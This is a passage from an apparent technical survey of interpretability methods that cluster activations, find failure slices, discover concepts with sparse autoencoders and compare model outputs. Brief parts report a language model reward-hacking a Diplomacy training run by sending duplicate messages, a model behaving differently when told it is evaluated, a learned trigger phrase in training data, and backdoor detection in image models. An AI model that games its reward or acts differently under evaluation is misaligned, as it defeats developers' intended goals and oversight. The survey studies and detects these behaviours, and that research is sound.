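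Later work found triggers for which the assumption fails. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), a backdoor triggered by a single pixel leaves poisoned and clean images poorly separated. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports silhouette scores for sets of clean images and for mixed sets that also contained images with a trigger. The scores overlapped, and many of the clean sets scored higher than the mixed ones. This test was harder than the original because these triggers work on unpoisoned models, so there was no mislabelled training data to find.

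### Explanations: finding shortcuts

A model can rely on the same feature in two inputs even when their activations differ, so clustering explanations looks for shared reasons more directly than clustering activations. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which clusters explanations for image classifiers. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

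SpRAy first makes a heatmap for each image with layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique passes the model's output score backwards through the layers, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it in proportion to their contributions. For example, if two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with a share of 8, they get 6 and 2. The pixels' scores add up to the output score.

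The method then shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and applies spectral clustering, which links similar heatmaps in a graph and computes the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph. The matrix has one zero eigenvalue for each unconnected piece of the graph. In real data, the number of small eigenvalues before a jump, called an eigengap, suggests the number of clusters. A person then inspects the clusters.

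The researchers applied SpRAy to the horse images in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier was of an older type, based on Fisher vectors. Its heatmaps formed four clusters:

- a horse and rider
- hurdles and other equestrian surroundings
- a copyright tag in upright images
- a copyright tag in wide images

The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. Cutting it out greatly weakened the classifier's evidence for a horse, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse. These edits confirm that the classifier used the tag, whereas a cluster of heatmaps alone could only suggest it.

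Lapuschkin and colleagues had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, so their result for aeroplanes is better evidence for SpRAy. They had looked through a neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing anything odd about aeroplanes. But the eigengaps for aeroplanes were large, and the clusters showed that the network was using the plain blue padding that preprocessing had added around the edges of the images. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

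SpRAy produced two clusters for one copyright tag because it compares heatmaps by position, and the classifier uses the tag in different places in different images. It could also make the reverse error and group images in which the classifier uses different features in the same place, because a heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not what the model recognises there.

In the original study, researchers examined the cluster structure by hand. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended the method to larger datasets by using an intermediate result of the spectral clustering to draw two-dimensional maps for people to inspect. Researchers have since also used SpRAy to help repair models. Many repair methods require labels showing which training images contain the misleading feature, and labelling them by hand is often impractical.

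In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) ran each of these methods twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. Their training sets were small, and images without the usual link between the misleading feature and the class were very rare. SpRAy struggled with this imbalance and with complex features, but Delzer and Bender know of no broadly suitable alternative for finding the groups, apart from labelling by hand. The most reliable of the five repair methods, which adds counterfactual images to the training data, was the only one that didn't need group labels.

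### Errors: finding groups on which a model fails

SpRAy can reveal a bad reason behind a correct answer. When the correct answers are known, researchers can also search directly for slices, which are groups of similar inputs on which the model does badly. This search is called slice discovery.

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for one region of a model's last hidden layer at a time. Each input $i$ has an activation $x_i$ and a loss $\ell_i$. A spotlight with centre $\mu$ and sharpness $\tau$ gives the input a weight $k_i$, and the algorithm solves

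$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\ \frac{\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i k_i\ge S,\qquad k_i=\max\big(1-\tau\|x_i-\mu\|^2,\,0\big).$$

The spotlight algorithm looks for the region with the highest average loss among those with a total weight of at least $S$. Without this minimum, the best spotlight would contain only the input with the highest loss. To find further regions, the algorithm lowers the losses of inputs it has already covered and searches again. Unlike k-means, it doesn't have to place every input in a group.

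On a sentiment classifier trained on English, one spotlight contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative. Sorting by loss alone would have hidden this pattern, because the individual reviews with the highest loss were mostly mislabelled. Spotlights on a face classifier contained side views, young children and faces in shadow, but the results for chest X-rays and a question-answering dataset were less clear. d'Eon and colleagues set the spotlight size to 2% of the data for images and 5% for everything else, because the smallest spotlights they tried had no recognisable theme.

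That evaluation relied on the researchers' own reading of the groups. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built a test with known answers. It has 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model and at least one labelled slice on which the model does worse. Some slices are rare types of input, some break a correlation that the model relies on, and others have unreliable labels.

Their method, also called Domino, embeds the inputs with a model such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same space. It then fits a mixture model by maximising

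$$\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j} P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

where $S_j$ is slice $j$, $z_i$ is the embedding of input $i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer and $\hat y_i$ is the model's prediction. If $\gamma$ is 0, this is ordinary clustering by content. A very large $\gamma$ would group inputs by their combination of correct answer and prediction, such as all the false positives, however little they had in common. Finally, Domino describes each slice with the phrase whose embedding best matches it, after subtracting the average of the slice's main class.

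Domino found the labelled slice in 36% of the settings, while earlier methods, including Spotlight, found it in at most 23%. The phrase Domino ranked first was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of the natural-image settings, depending on the type of slice. The main score was the share of the ten top-ranked inputs that belong to the slice, so it barely measures how much of the rest of the slice a method finds.

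For trained image classifiers, CLIP and another general-purpose embedding both scored nearly 15 percentage points higher than the classifier's own activations. The gap was much smaller for slices that break a correlation. Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest that a model has to represent a misleading feature to rely on it, which makes the feature easier to find in its activations. A rare type of input that the model never learned to distinguish may not stand out there at all. Grouping inputs by another model's embedding therefore gives better slices, but these slices only show where a classifier fails and don't identify the internal cause.

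### Do slices help people understand a model?

A developer usually has to describe a slice in words before acting on it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether those descriptions are correct. Fifteen computer-science students each described 12 groups of 20 photographs on which an object detector did badly. The groups came from Domino, from a similar method called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the detector's errors. The researchers then collected new photographs that matched each description and measured the detector's accuracy on them. A description counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the average for that object.

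| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fit the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

The only statistically significant difference in correct descriptions was between Domino and random errors. Both methods differed significantly from random errors in the number of photographs that fit. The percentages cover 136 of the 180 descriptions, because the researchers couldn't find at least 15 matching photographs for the rest. The results therefore provide little evidence about groups that are rare in the data.

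Descriptions that fitted their slices well were no more likely to be correct. For the two slice-discovery methods, 60% of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the methods look for errors. For example, suppose a detector misses 30% of all trains and also 30% of the 100 trains photographed at night. A slice containing 20 of the 30 missed night trains would have a clear theme and an error rate of 100%, even though the detector misses night trains no more often than other trains.

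People also interpreted the same slice differently. Three participants described each slice, and for slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three agreed on only 25% and all gave different descriptions for 30%. Inspecting a cluster is therefore another source of error, so even a convincing label should be checked on new examples, including ones the model gets right.

### Clustering tokens by how a language model responds

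A language model makes a prediction at every token, so researchers can cluster tokens in context. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, represent each token by its susceptibilities, which measure how parts of the model respond when that token carries slightly more weight in the data. For a token $y$ that follows a context $x$, the susceptibility of a component $C$ is

$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big].$$

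The covariance is taken over many slightly altered copies $w$ of the trained weights. $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on this token, $L$ is the average loss over all tokens, and $\phi_C$ is the change in $L$ when only the weights of component $C$ change. The components are attention heads, which carry information between tokens. The vector has one entry for each head.

The theory behind the method predicts that tokens with similar reasons for following their contexts will have similar vectors. But tokens with different reasons can also have similar vectors if the model hasn't learned the pattern that distinguishes them.

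The researchers computed these vectors for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a small language model, and linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours. They then looked for groups with low conductance, which is the total weight of links leaving the group divided by the total weight of links at its members. If the links at a group's members have a total weight of 200, and those leaving the group have a total weight of 30, its conductance is 0.15. A random set of tokens has a conductance of about 1.

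The algorithm picks a random token, ranks the tokens around it by how often a random walk from that token reaches them, and cuts the ranking where conductance is lowest. If the cut includes almost everything the walk reached, the starting token was in the dense centre of the data, and the algorithm discards that region without forming a cluster. It also discards isolated tokens whose best group has fewer than 20 members. The algorithm therefore doesn't fix the number of clusters in advance or force every token into one, but its clusters describe the edges of the data better than the centre.

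The method produced 510 clusters, with themes such as prepositions, months and seasons, and the closing brackets of HTML tags. The words "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. An asterisk falls into different clusters depending on whether it means multiplication or marks emphasis. Gordon and colleagues take this as a sign of different mechanisms, but multiplication and emphasis also tend to occur in different kinds of document, so an ordinary text embedding might separate them too. Dollar signs are better evidence, because those that open a formula and those that close one fall into different clusters even though they come from the same documents.

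About half of the clusters (259 of 510) matched a latent from sparse autoencoders trained on a larger model, Pythia-70M. This agreement between two quite different methods is useful, although neither provides a correct answer to check the other against. The original clusters also stayed well separated in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but new searches of the larger models found only 241 to 358 clusters. Larger models have presumably learned more patterns, so the lower number probably reflects noisier measurements or overlapping clusters. The method also needs a lot of computing power. Runs used 16 to 40 high-end processors for up to five days, and nobody has demonstrated the method on a frontier model.

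### Clusters in an agent's reasoning

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, clustered the sentences that the language model gpt-oss-20b wrote while deciding how to move through a small grid, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers averaged one layer's activations over each sentence to get a vector with 2,880 entries. They reduced these vectors to 100 dimensions, keeping 78% of the variation, and ran k-means with 12 clusters on a sample of 25,000 sentences.

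They then compared the clusters with independent labels for what each sentence was doing, such as reading the grid, working out a move or stating a conclusion. Their measure was normalised mutual information (NMI). Mutual information is the amount that knowing a sentence's cluster reduces uncertainty about its label:

$$I(C;L)=\sum_{c,l}p(c,l)\log\frac{p(c,l)}{p(c)\,p(l)}.$$

Here $p(c,l)$ is the share of all sentences that are in cluster $c$ and have label $l$. A common way to normalise the mutual information is to divide it by the average of the uncertainties about the cluster and the label. The result is 0 if the cluster and label are independent and 1 if the two groupings are identical.

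The normalized mutual information (NMI) between the clusters and the labels was 0.131 on 20,366 sentences. Two equal clusters and two equally common labels would give about the same value if 71% of each cluster had one label and 29% had the other. Naming the clusters after the labels would often be wrong, and Okcu and colleagues sensibly refer to them by number.

The NMI of 0.131 may be low partly because the clusters make finer distinctions than the labels. Twelve equal clusters that each fitted inside one of four equal categories would score only about 0.72. The labels also came from a language model and were unreliable for one of the four broad categories. Neither problem seems large enough to explain such a low score, so the activations probably vary mostly in ways the labels don't capture.

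The researchers also tried HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions. It estimates the density around each point from the distance to its nearest neighbours, then raises the required density step by step and keeps the groups that last over a wide range of densities. It treats the remaining points as noise. HDBSCAN found better-separated clusters but left 77.1% of the sentences unassigned.

The exact share depends on settings such as the minimum cluster size, but it suggests that most of the sentences are spread fairly continuously and that k-means divides them into 12 clusters without clear gaps between them. Okcu and colleagues kept k-means because they wanted every sentence in a cluster. Among the methods that assign every sentence, k-means also had the best Calinski–Harabasz score, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them. That score can help choose between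 such methods, but it doesn't show that natural groups exist.

Even arbitrary clusters can be useful for measurement. In each decision, the model's preferred move stopped changing at some point. One cluster accounted for 14.0% of the sentences at that point but only 5.9% of sentences at comparable positions in the same decisions. This comparison rules out the explanation that the cluster simply becomes more common later in the reasoning. Several clusters were also more common when the preferred move changed, whether for better or worse, which suggests that they reflect a change of decision rather than the detection of a mistake.

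### Does the model use what the clusters show?

A cluster of activations may reflect the inputs' topic or another property that doesn't affect the model's answer. Clustering on sparse-autoencoder latents or circuits instead may get closer to the mechanism, but researchers still need to change the input or the model's internals and check whether the output changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this by removing and inserting the copyright tag.

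The grid experiments show why this is needed. Okcu and colleagues could predict from the activations of the last few tokens how close the model was to a firm decision, with a correlation of 0.77. But when they pushed those activations in a direction associated with a particular move, the model switched to that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random push of equal size. Replacing the activations for the last 12 tokens with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases. Adding a sentence to the reasoning to say that the second-choice move was correct changed the choice in 62.5% of cases even when the model was at least 95% confident in its eventual move. Okcu and colleagues did not run these tests on the 12 clusters, so the cluster that is common at the point of decision could be a by-product of deciding.

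## Discovering concepts across a dataset

Concept discovery looks for parts that recur across a dataset, such as a wheel, a polite refusal or a switch into French, and records which inputs contain each one. An input can therefore belong to many cohorts at once, whereas clustering puts it in only one group. This is useful because a photograph or a chatbot's reply usually contains several things that could matter.

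### From image segments to concepts

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, an early automatic method for discovering concepts. ACE explains one class of images at a time, such as police vans. It cuts every photograph into segments of several sizes, such as a patch of paint or a whole wheel. It resizes the segments, runs them through the network and clusters their activations at a chosen layer.

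ACE scores each cluster's importance with an existing measure called TCAV. A linear classifier learns to separate the cluster's activations from those of random images, which gives a direction $v$ in activation space that stands for the concept. The score is the share of the class's photographs on which a small step in that direction raises the output for the class:

$$\frac{\big|\{x\in X_k:\ \nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v>0\}\big|}{|X_k|}.$$

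Here $X_k$ is the set of photographs of class $k$, $f(x)$ is the layer's activation, and $h_k$ maps that activation to the network's output for class $k$.

Unlike SpRAy, ACE compares cut-out segments, so their original position in the photograph doesn't matter. But its score measures how often a concept raises the output, not by how much, so a concept that raises it only slightly on every photograph scores 1. ACE also puts each segment in a single cluster, even if the segment shows both fur and grass.

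CRAFT, which Fel, Picard and colleagues proposed in 2023, allows an image crop to contain several concepts. It puts a model's activations on many image crops into a matrix $A$ and approximates it as the product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries, $A \approx UW$. Each row of $W$ is a concept's direction, and each row of $U$ lists how much of every concept one crop contains. If a concept still mixes several things, CRAFT splits it using activations from an earlier layer. To score the concepts' importance, it varies their amounts and measures how much of the resulting variation in the model's output comes from each.

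### How much of a behaviour a few concepts cover

Neither score shows which combination of concepts would be enough for a prediction. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for such combinations. They start from a behaviour, meaning a set of images on which the model does the same thing, such as labelling ships correctly. For each image they search for two kinds of explanation:

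- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when the method erases all the others from the activation.
- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction.

For one group of correctly labelled ships, "harbour" alone was an abductive explanation. The method chooses concepts from a list of 150 to 300 words, so it can't discover concepts outside that list. It turns each word into a direction by averaging CLIP's embeddings of captions that contain it, and uses a linear map to translate between CLIP's space and the classifier's. To keep the search manageable, it also assumes that restoring an erased concept never moves the model away from its original prediction.

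An explanation's coverage is the share of the behaviour's images to which it applies. For a set of several explanations, Canizales and colleagues count the images that at least one of them explains, and ask how high that number can go with $K$ explanations:

$$\text{MaxCov@}K=\max_{|S|=K}\Big|\bigcup_{e\in S}B_e\Big|,$$

where $B_e$ is the set of images that explanation $e$ covers. Take ten ship photographs, and let "harbour" explain numbers 1 to 6, "sea" 4 to 8, and "mast" 9 and 10. The best single explanation covers six photographs, the best two cover eight, and all three cover ten. Finding the best set is hard in general, so the method repeatedly adds whichever explanation covers the most images not yet covered.

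For each of the four behaviours in the main experiments, five or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image under at least one of the three ways of erasing concepts. Explanations with one or two concepts usually covered more images than longer ones. Full coverage was easier to reach because the researchers left out images whose prediction changed even when the method kept every concept, and because many of the remaining images had a large number of explanations. For correctly classified cats, one search found an average of 714 abductive explanations per image.

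An explanation can have high coverage without being sensible. For satellite photographs of annual crops that CLIP classified correctly, "fairy" and "coal" were among the five explanations with the highest coverage. Coverage can't show whether the classifier relies on something irrelevant or the direction that stands for "fairy" picks up something else in the photographs, such as a texture.

### Learning a dictionary of concepts from text

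A sparse autoencoder removes the need for a word list. Like CRAFT, it rewrites an activation as a sum of shared directions, but its dictionary is much larger and it can process new inputs immediately. For an activation $x$ with $d$ entries, it computes

$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $a$ has one entry per latent, and there are usually many more than $d$ latents. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that latent $i$ contributes to the reconstruction $\hat x$. Training makes $\hat x$ close to $x$ while limiting how many latents are active, either by penalising large values in $a$ or by keeping only the largest ones.

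In the loan network, for example, an applicant whose income is $30,000 too low and whose debt ratio is 40 percentage points too high has the activation (3, 4). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can represent this as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The limit on active latents favours the third direction, which somebody might label "low income and heavy debts".

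Jiang and colleagues built their data-analysis toolkit on an existing sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents. The company Goodfire had trained it on layer 50 of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, using a million chatbot conversations. Only 61,521 of the latents came with labels, partly because Goodfire had removed many harmful ones. To write new labels, the researchers mark the tokens on which a latent is active and tell the labelling model to consider the preceding words too, since the latent may respond to a longer pattern that ends at the marked token.

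Llama acts as the reader. It processes a text, and the toolkit records each latent's highest activation on any token:

$$v_i=\max_t\, a_i(t).$$

Max-pooling turns a text of any length into one vector with a labelled entry for each concept. For most tasks, the toolkit records only whether each latent was active anywhere in the text. The model that reads the texts need not be the model under study, so one Llama model can process the replies of many chatbots. However, the vectors describe only those replies, not the chatbots' internals.

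### Comparing two models' replies

To compare two models, the toolkit gives both the same prompts and subtracts the frequencies of each latent. The figures below are invented.

| Latent | Active in A's replies | Active in B's replies | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers further help | 62% | 24% | +38 |
| Asks for a missing detail | 31% | 11% | +20 |
| Mentions dogs | 2.2% | 2.0% | +0.2 |
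| Uses a table | 9% | 40% | −31 |

The models answer the same prompts, so dogs come up about equally often, and the large differences reflect how the models answer. The toolkit takes up to 200 latents with the largest differences, leaving out any that differ by less than 3 percentage points, and writes new labels for them. A language model then merges the labels into at most ten statements. A language-model judge checks every reply against each statement, and a statement counts as verified if its frequency still differs between the models by more than one percentage point.

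The last step matters because max-pooling favours long replies. If a latent is wrongly active on one token in 10,000, it will appear in about 1% of 100-token replies but almost 10% of 1,000-token replies, so a model that writes longer replies could seem to have more of nearly every concept.

Jiang and colleagues first tested the comparison on datasets with known differences. One contained film descriptions sorted by genre, and the other chatbot replies that a language model had rewritten in 13 tones. GPT-5 scored each of the top five latents 1 if it matched the true difference, 0.5 if it was related and 0 otherwise. The average was 0.75 for films and 0.8 for tones. The researchers also showed GPT-5 both datasets and asked for the main difference. Its answers scored 0.90 and 0.78, so the sparse autoencoder had no advantage on differences this obvious.

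The toolkit did better when comparing one model with nine others on 1,000 chat prompts. It found that Grok-4 asked for more context or detail 46 percentage points more often than the runner-up, GPT-5. The researchers also tested two baselines. In both, a language model describes how the replies to each prompt differ, then either summarises or clusters its descriptions. The toolkit's statements had larger verified differences on average, but the clustering baseline also found Grok-4's invitations to clarify or continue, and measured almost the same gap. Both baselines missed the toolkit's finding that GPT-OSS-120B's replies often contained garbled special characters.

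The baselines used 2 to 8 times as many tokens. The saving was largest when comparing many models, since the reader processes each reply once and can reuse the result. These counts cover only the search for statements, and checking the statements still requires a judge to read all the replies. Tokens from different models also don't cost the same.

A real difference can also be easy to misinterpret. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote more structured solutions to programming problems when a system prompt told it that it was being evaluated. Telling it that it was deployed in production had a similar effect, so much of the change may come from having a system prompt at all rather than from being told about an evaluation.

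### Finding concepts that occur together

The same vectors can reveal pairs of concepts that occur together unusually often. Jiang and colleagues measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}.$$

$P(i)$ is the share of documents in which latent $i$ is active, and $P(i,j)$ is the share in which latents $i$ and $j$ are both active. The numerator compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were independent. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. The result is 0 for independent latents and 1 for latents that only occur together.

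For example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 documents are in Croatian and 20 contain emoji, including all 10 Croatian ones. If the two features were independent, they would occur together in 0.02% of documents, but they occur together in 1%, 50 times as often. The NPMI is $\log 50/\log 100$, or about 0.85. Unlike the mutual information between clusters and labels in the previous section, this score can be high for a very rare pair.

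Most high-scoring pairs are uninteresting, such as "dog" and "pet", so the toolkit keeps only those whose labels have dissimilar embeddings. In the main test, the researchers added 10 texts with an unusual combination, such as Croatian with emoji or baseball rules with slang, to 990 ordinary texts. The planted combinations appeared among the remaining pairs. When a language model read a larger collection in ten batches, each with about 1% planted texts, it identified the baseball combination in every batch but the Croatian one in only one batch.

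The test was somewhat easier than real use because the researchers knew which keywords to look for. The 61,521 labelled latents form about 1.9 billion pairs. Two latents that are each active in only one document get a perfect score if it is the same document, so a user has to set a minimum frequency and read the texts behind each pair. On real internet comments, latents for offensive language occurred together with latents for race, gender and religion. In the training data of the chat model Tulu-3, the method led the researchers to a trigger phrase that the model had learned.

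### Clustering and searching by a chosen property

Ordinary embeddings mostly group texts by topic. The entries of the new vectors have labels, so a user can keep only those related to another property. Jiang and colleagues took 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems and kept the 500 latents whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". They measured the similarity of two solutions by dividing the number of latents active in both by the number active in at least one. The resulting clusters distinguished solutions that used words like "first" and "then", solutions that used "so" and "since", and solutions that calculated directly. An ordinary embedding grouped the solutions by whether the problem was about money, time or quantities of objects.

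The clusters of reasoning styles were not clearly separated. A language model given only the cluster descriptions matched 55% to 75% of solutions to their original cluster. For clusters from the ordinary embedding, it correctly matched more than 90% of solutions in two of the three clusters, but 42% in the third.

The toolkit searches similarly, by finding latents whose labels match a query and ranking texts by a weighted sum of their activations. On a search for replies in which a model is stuck in a loop, an ordinary embedding returned text about loops, while the toolkit returned text that repeated itself. The toolkit's average precision, which is close to 1 when the matching texts come first, was 0.53 for this query, against 0.13 for the strongest baseline. But on a search for brief replies, it scored 0.43 against the strongest baseline's 0.66. The best-matching latent for that query was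 for instructions that ask for brevity, rather than for brief text.

### Finding the words that one model predicts better

The toolkit compares finished replies, whereas *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares how well two language models predict the same existing text. For each word, the method joins a contextual embedding of the word to the probabilities the two models gave it. It then trains a sparse autoencoder with 3,000 latents on these vectors. The two probabilities would have little influence among 768 embedding entries, so the method scales them up until they make up 70% of the vector's magnitude.

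Each latent defines a cohort of the words that activate it most, up to 50. The method keeps a cohort if the median difference between the two models' probabilities exceeds 0.1, or if one model's probability is typically more than about 2.7 times the other's. A language model labels the cohorts, and the researchers correct or discard bad labels.

They ran it on about 80 million words. Prediction quality is usually measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The chat version of Llama 2 7B was much worse overall than the base version, with a perplexity of 13.9 against 9.9, but it was better in 17 of the 26 cohorts, many of which involved stories, web markup and set phrases. Llama and another model family, OLMo, had nearly identical perplexities, yet comparing them produced the most cohorts. The average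 hid differences in both directions, as it did for feature importance.

Many of these differences are about punctuation and spacing, which may be weak evidence of how a model treats its users. Tjuatja and Neubig also checked whether the differences appear in text the models write. They chose eight strings, such as tabs and commas, and six differed in the expected direction at the usual 5% significance level. Only three of those would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests.

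### Following a training run

Latents can show how a model's behaviour changes during training. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied Qwen3-235B as it learned Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and often betray one another. They ran Qwen's messages and actions through the much smaller Gemma 3 and measured how strongly the activity of each Gemma latent correlated with the training step. They then used a language model to group latents with similar labels into what they call meta-features.

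One meta-feature showed the model increasingly adopting the persona of Napoleon. Another finding was reward hacking, where a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend. The game gave a small reward for each message, and the model began sending duplicates. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A plain text search confirmed both trends.

The latents might also have given early warning of a failing run. In a successful run, a latent linked to correctly ending a phase of the game became more active from step 6, while in an unsuccessful run it stayed flat. The two runs' rewards didn't diverge until step 9. But there was only one run of each kind, and the researchers identified the latent by comparing the two. To give useful warning, it would have to work on a new run without a successful one for comparison.

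Yan and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions help a language-model judge guess which of two excerpts came from later in training. The judge guessed with and without a description of what had changed. Its accuracy improved significantly with 26 of 29 descriptions from meta-features, 9 of 20 from single latents, and 3 of 14 from a language model that had summarised the games. The choice of excerpts somewhat favoured the latents, because one excerpt in each pair came from a passage where the latent was active.

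People benefited less. Seven of 12 meta-features raised their accuracy, one by 52 percentage points, but a description about using foreign languages lowered it by 28 points. Some of the excerpts in that case contained no foreign language. Each description had only about 15 responses, so the individual figures are rough. Experts' impressions of a description seem to be a poor guide to how useful it is. In a separate study, three developers of the game environment rated the language model's summaries the most helpful descriptions, but only one of the six summaries tested here raised accuracy.

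### Are the labels right?

All of these methods depend on short labels that a language model writes after seeing a few examples. A label can be too broad, describe the wrong part of the examples, or fail to show that the latent responds to two unrelated things. A high score doesn't guarantee that a label is accurate, since Yan and colleagues cite evidence that randomised baselines can score about as well as real latents.

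One response is to treat a label as a hypothesis and test it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes two AI agents built for this. The first takes groups of prompts, such as Spanish and non-Spanish text, and finds latents whose activations differ reliably between the groups. The second proposes several labels for a latent. For each label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, checks the results and revises the label. It changed the label of one latent from expressions of knowledge about technology to informal French in discussions of technical problems. For another, it found no single good label, because code and medical terms both remained plausible.

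The headline result is weaker than it looks because the comparison favoured revision. The researchers compared each original label with up to four revised ones, and counted a win for revision if any revised label ranked first. Revision won for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if one original and four revised labels were equally good and ranked at random, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time. A fairer test would compare the original with the final revision on prompts that neither had influenced.

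A bad label does limited harm in a dataset comparison if somebody checks the final statement against the texts, as Jiang and colleagues do. It does more harm in a search, because a person may never see a text that the label fails to match.

### Do the same latents appear again?

If latents were natural units of what a model represents, training a second sparse autoencoder on the same model should find most of them again. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. They paired the latents of the two autoencoders one to one, once by encoder direction, which determines when a latent activates, and once by decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction. A latent has a consistent counterpart if both pairings give it the same partner.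 It is a strict match if the cosine similarity is also above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions, where 1 means identical directions.

These are the results for two types of sparse autoencoder on the language model Gemma 2 2B:

| Type | Training tokens | Consistent counterpart | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
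| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Even with 50 million tokens, fewer than half of the latents were strict matches, although the smaller dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the large one. When a latent and its counterpart are not a strict match, they can represent quite different concepts. For example, one latent for medical words had a counterpart for mathematical expressions and code.

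This experiment varied the amount of data, but Ghosh and colleagues report that earlier studies found substantially different latents when only the random starting point changed. Those studies found, however, that different dictionaries span similar spaces overall and that the unstable latents carry little of the information needed for reconstruction. Two dictionaries may therefore divide the same material in different ways.

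A comparison of two models remains valid if both sets of replies go through the same dictionary, since any oddities in it affect both. Tracking a population from month to month also requires keeping the reader and the dictionary fixed. But a missing latent is poor evidence that a behaviour is absent. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the test of planted combinations with a dictionary of about 16,000 latents from a small Gemma model, they found none of the combinations, and no latent in that dictionary had a label for Croatian.

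### Words or meaning?

A sparse autoencoder usually learns from one token's activation at a time, so many latents respond to particular words or formatting. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another. A latent that responds to "wait" would miss "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", but would activate on a request to wait by the entrance.

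One study trained sparse autoencoders on the average activation over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Some reconstruct the chunk's own average. Others predict the average of a neighbouring chunk in the same document, which favours information the two chunks share, such as their subject, over exact wording.

In a random sample of latents, 34.8% of those from the first version stood for a meaning that no simple rule about wording could explain, compared with 17.2% of those from a standard token-level dictionary. After the researchers removed cue words such as "wait", the first version still detected 66% of passages with backtracking, while two token-level methods detected under 5%. When a chunk and its neighbour had few words in common, the second version ranked the neighbour in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level method. That comparison doesn't apply directly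 to Jiang and colleagues' toolkit, because Wang and colleagues averaged the token-level latents over each chunk instead of taking the maximum.

Averaging also makes brief events harder to detect. If a latent has an activation of 10 on one token out of 500 and 0 on the rest, its maximum is 10 but its average is 0.02. Chunk-level methods average the model's activations first, which similarly dilutes the signal from a single threatening sentence in a long reply. Chunk-level latents therefore suit questions about a text's topic or reasoning, while max-pooled token latents are more likely to register something that happens once.

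## Circuits found on a whole dataset and on subsets of it

A sparse autoencoder can list the concepts in a set of texts, while a circuit should also show how the model gets from a prompt to its answer. Most published circuits explain a cohort rather than a single prompt. The cohort is a task, such as adding two numbers, which researchers represent by writing a few hundred prompts.

### Score, average, select, test

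*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the workflow most of these studies share. Researchers treat a language model as a network made up of attention heads, MLPs (the blocks that process each token separately) and the connections between them. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has 32,491 connections, and Llama 3.1 8B has about a million.

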